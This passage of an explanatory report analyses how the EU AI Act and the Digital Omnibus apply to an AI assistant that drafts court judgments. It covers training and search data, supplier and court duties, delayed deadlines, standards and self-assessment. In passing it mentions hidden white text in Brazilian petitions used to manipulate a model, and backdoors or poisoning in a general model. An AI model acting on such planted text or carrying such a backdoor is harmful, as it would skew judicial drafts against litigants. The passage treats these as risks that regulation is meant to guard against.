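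Suppliers of systems that continue to learn after release must also reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If the assistant were trained each month on newly signed judgments, a slant in its own drafts could return as training data. If the court only added those judgments to the search collection, this rule might not apply because the model itself would not be learning, but the next draft could still copy the slant from those judgments.

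Article 15 also calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. The white text in Brazilian petitions is an example of such an input. A backdoor in the general model would be much harder for the supplier to find than that text.

The Act defines training data as data used to adjust a model's parameters. The search collection and the parties' filings therefore seem to fall outside Article 10's rules on training data, although other duties apply:

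| Text | Main duty | Who can inspect it directly |
|---|---|---|
| General model's training data | Model developer documents it | Model developer |
| 40,000 fine-tuning judgments | Supplier meets Article 10 | Supplier and national regulator |
| Search collection | Supplier ensures accuracy, and the court checks inputs it controls | Supplier or court, depending on who runs it |
| Parties' filings | Supplier protects the system against manipulated inputs | Court and parties |

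A court that controls the input data must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It can do this for its own archive, but it cannot choose what the parties argue. The court must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs the court controls for at least six months. The court must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, whereas Brazil's rules let judges decide whether to mention AI in a ruling.

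### Training data the supplier has never seen

It is unclear how far Article 10 reaches into the general model's original training data. The high-risk system depends on that training, which suggests that its supplier is responsible for it, but the supplier did not choose the data and cannot correct it. If a system does not use techniques involving model training, Article 10 applies only to the test data. A supplier that had only added a search collection to a finished model might try to rely on that rule, but the system would still contain a trained model.

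The Omnibus states more explicitly that a company supplying a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's supplier on the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply. National law must now include fines for breaking this duty. However, technical access might mean permission to run tests rather than access to the training data.

Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers must document the training process, including the type and origin of the data, how they selected and cleaned it, and any methods they used to detect bias. They must give this documentation to regulators on request and a more limited account to companies building on the model. They must also publish a summary of the training content and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of openly licensed models don't have to prepare the technical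 documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

These rules do not impose Article 10's quality standards on the general model, so a developer could accurately report that its data contained few judgments in the minority language and would not have to add more.

A national regulator can demand full access to the datasets the court's supplier used. If missing information about the general model blocks its investigation, it can ask the EU's AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office can demand documents from the model's developer and evaluate the model. Regulators therefore have a much better chance of learning about the model's training data than the supplier does, although a description of billions of documents would rarely identify the source of one biased answer.

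### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by 16 months because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus, which made this change, took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

Many older court systems will have longer to comply. The duties apply to a high-risk system already in use on December 2, 2027, only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. If the tenancy courts installed their assistant in November 2027 and did not change its design significantly, they could use it for more than two and a half years before it had to comply.

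The Omnibus also kept national authorities in charge of supervising AI systems used in the administration of justice, even when one company develops both the model and the court tool. The AI Office supervises many other systems whose developer also built the underlying model. The national authorities may not interfere with how judges decide cases, so they can investigate a court tool but cannot overturn a judgment drafted with it.

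### The case for the rules, and the objections

The European Commission argues on its *AI Act* web page that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess. This is a strong reason to require checks before a court uses a tool. A tenant who sees one judgment is unlikely to spot a pattern across 40,000 judgments, but the supplier can examine all of them.

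Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" arguably give suppliers little idea of what will pass. Technical standards are supposed to make these terms more precise, and a supplier that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

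Only one such standard was in place by then. It covers quality management, meaning a company's procedures for meeting its obligations, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained official status on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standards for data quality, bias and accuracy were still in development. The classification guidelines were also still a draft, with no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*.

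Self-assessment is a more serious weakness. The court assistant's supplier checks its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need an outside assessor. Regulators can investigate later and fines are possible, but a supplier has an interest in finding that its data is good enough. These duties have not begun to apply, so they have no enforcement record yet.

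*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues the opposite, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly delayed those demands. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. Spread over 500 judges, that is about €48 to €81 each. The same cost could discourage a small company from serving a single court, although the Omnibus allows smaller firms simpler paperwork. The estimate is not specific to legal tools, and thorough bias testing in two languages might cost more.

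The burden seems reasonable for software that drafts judgments, particularly as the high-risk category excludes so much. It excludes lawyers' tools, even though citations invented by those tools have ended up in judges' orders. It also initially excludes a general chatbot if its maker did not intend it for judicial work. A court that adopts the chatbot to draft judgments may take on the supplier's duties because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. The maker can avoid the duty to help the court by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance.

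The European Commission would also exclude some tools made for judges, such as a system that builds a chronology from the evidence, reasoning that it organises facts without evaluating them. But a chronology can omit a crucial fact, as the summary did when it left out the phone company's refund.
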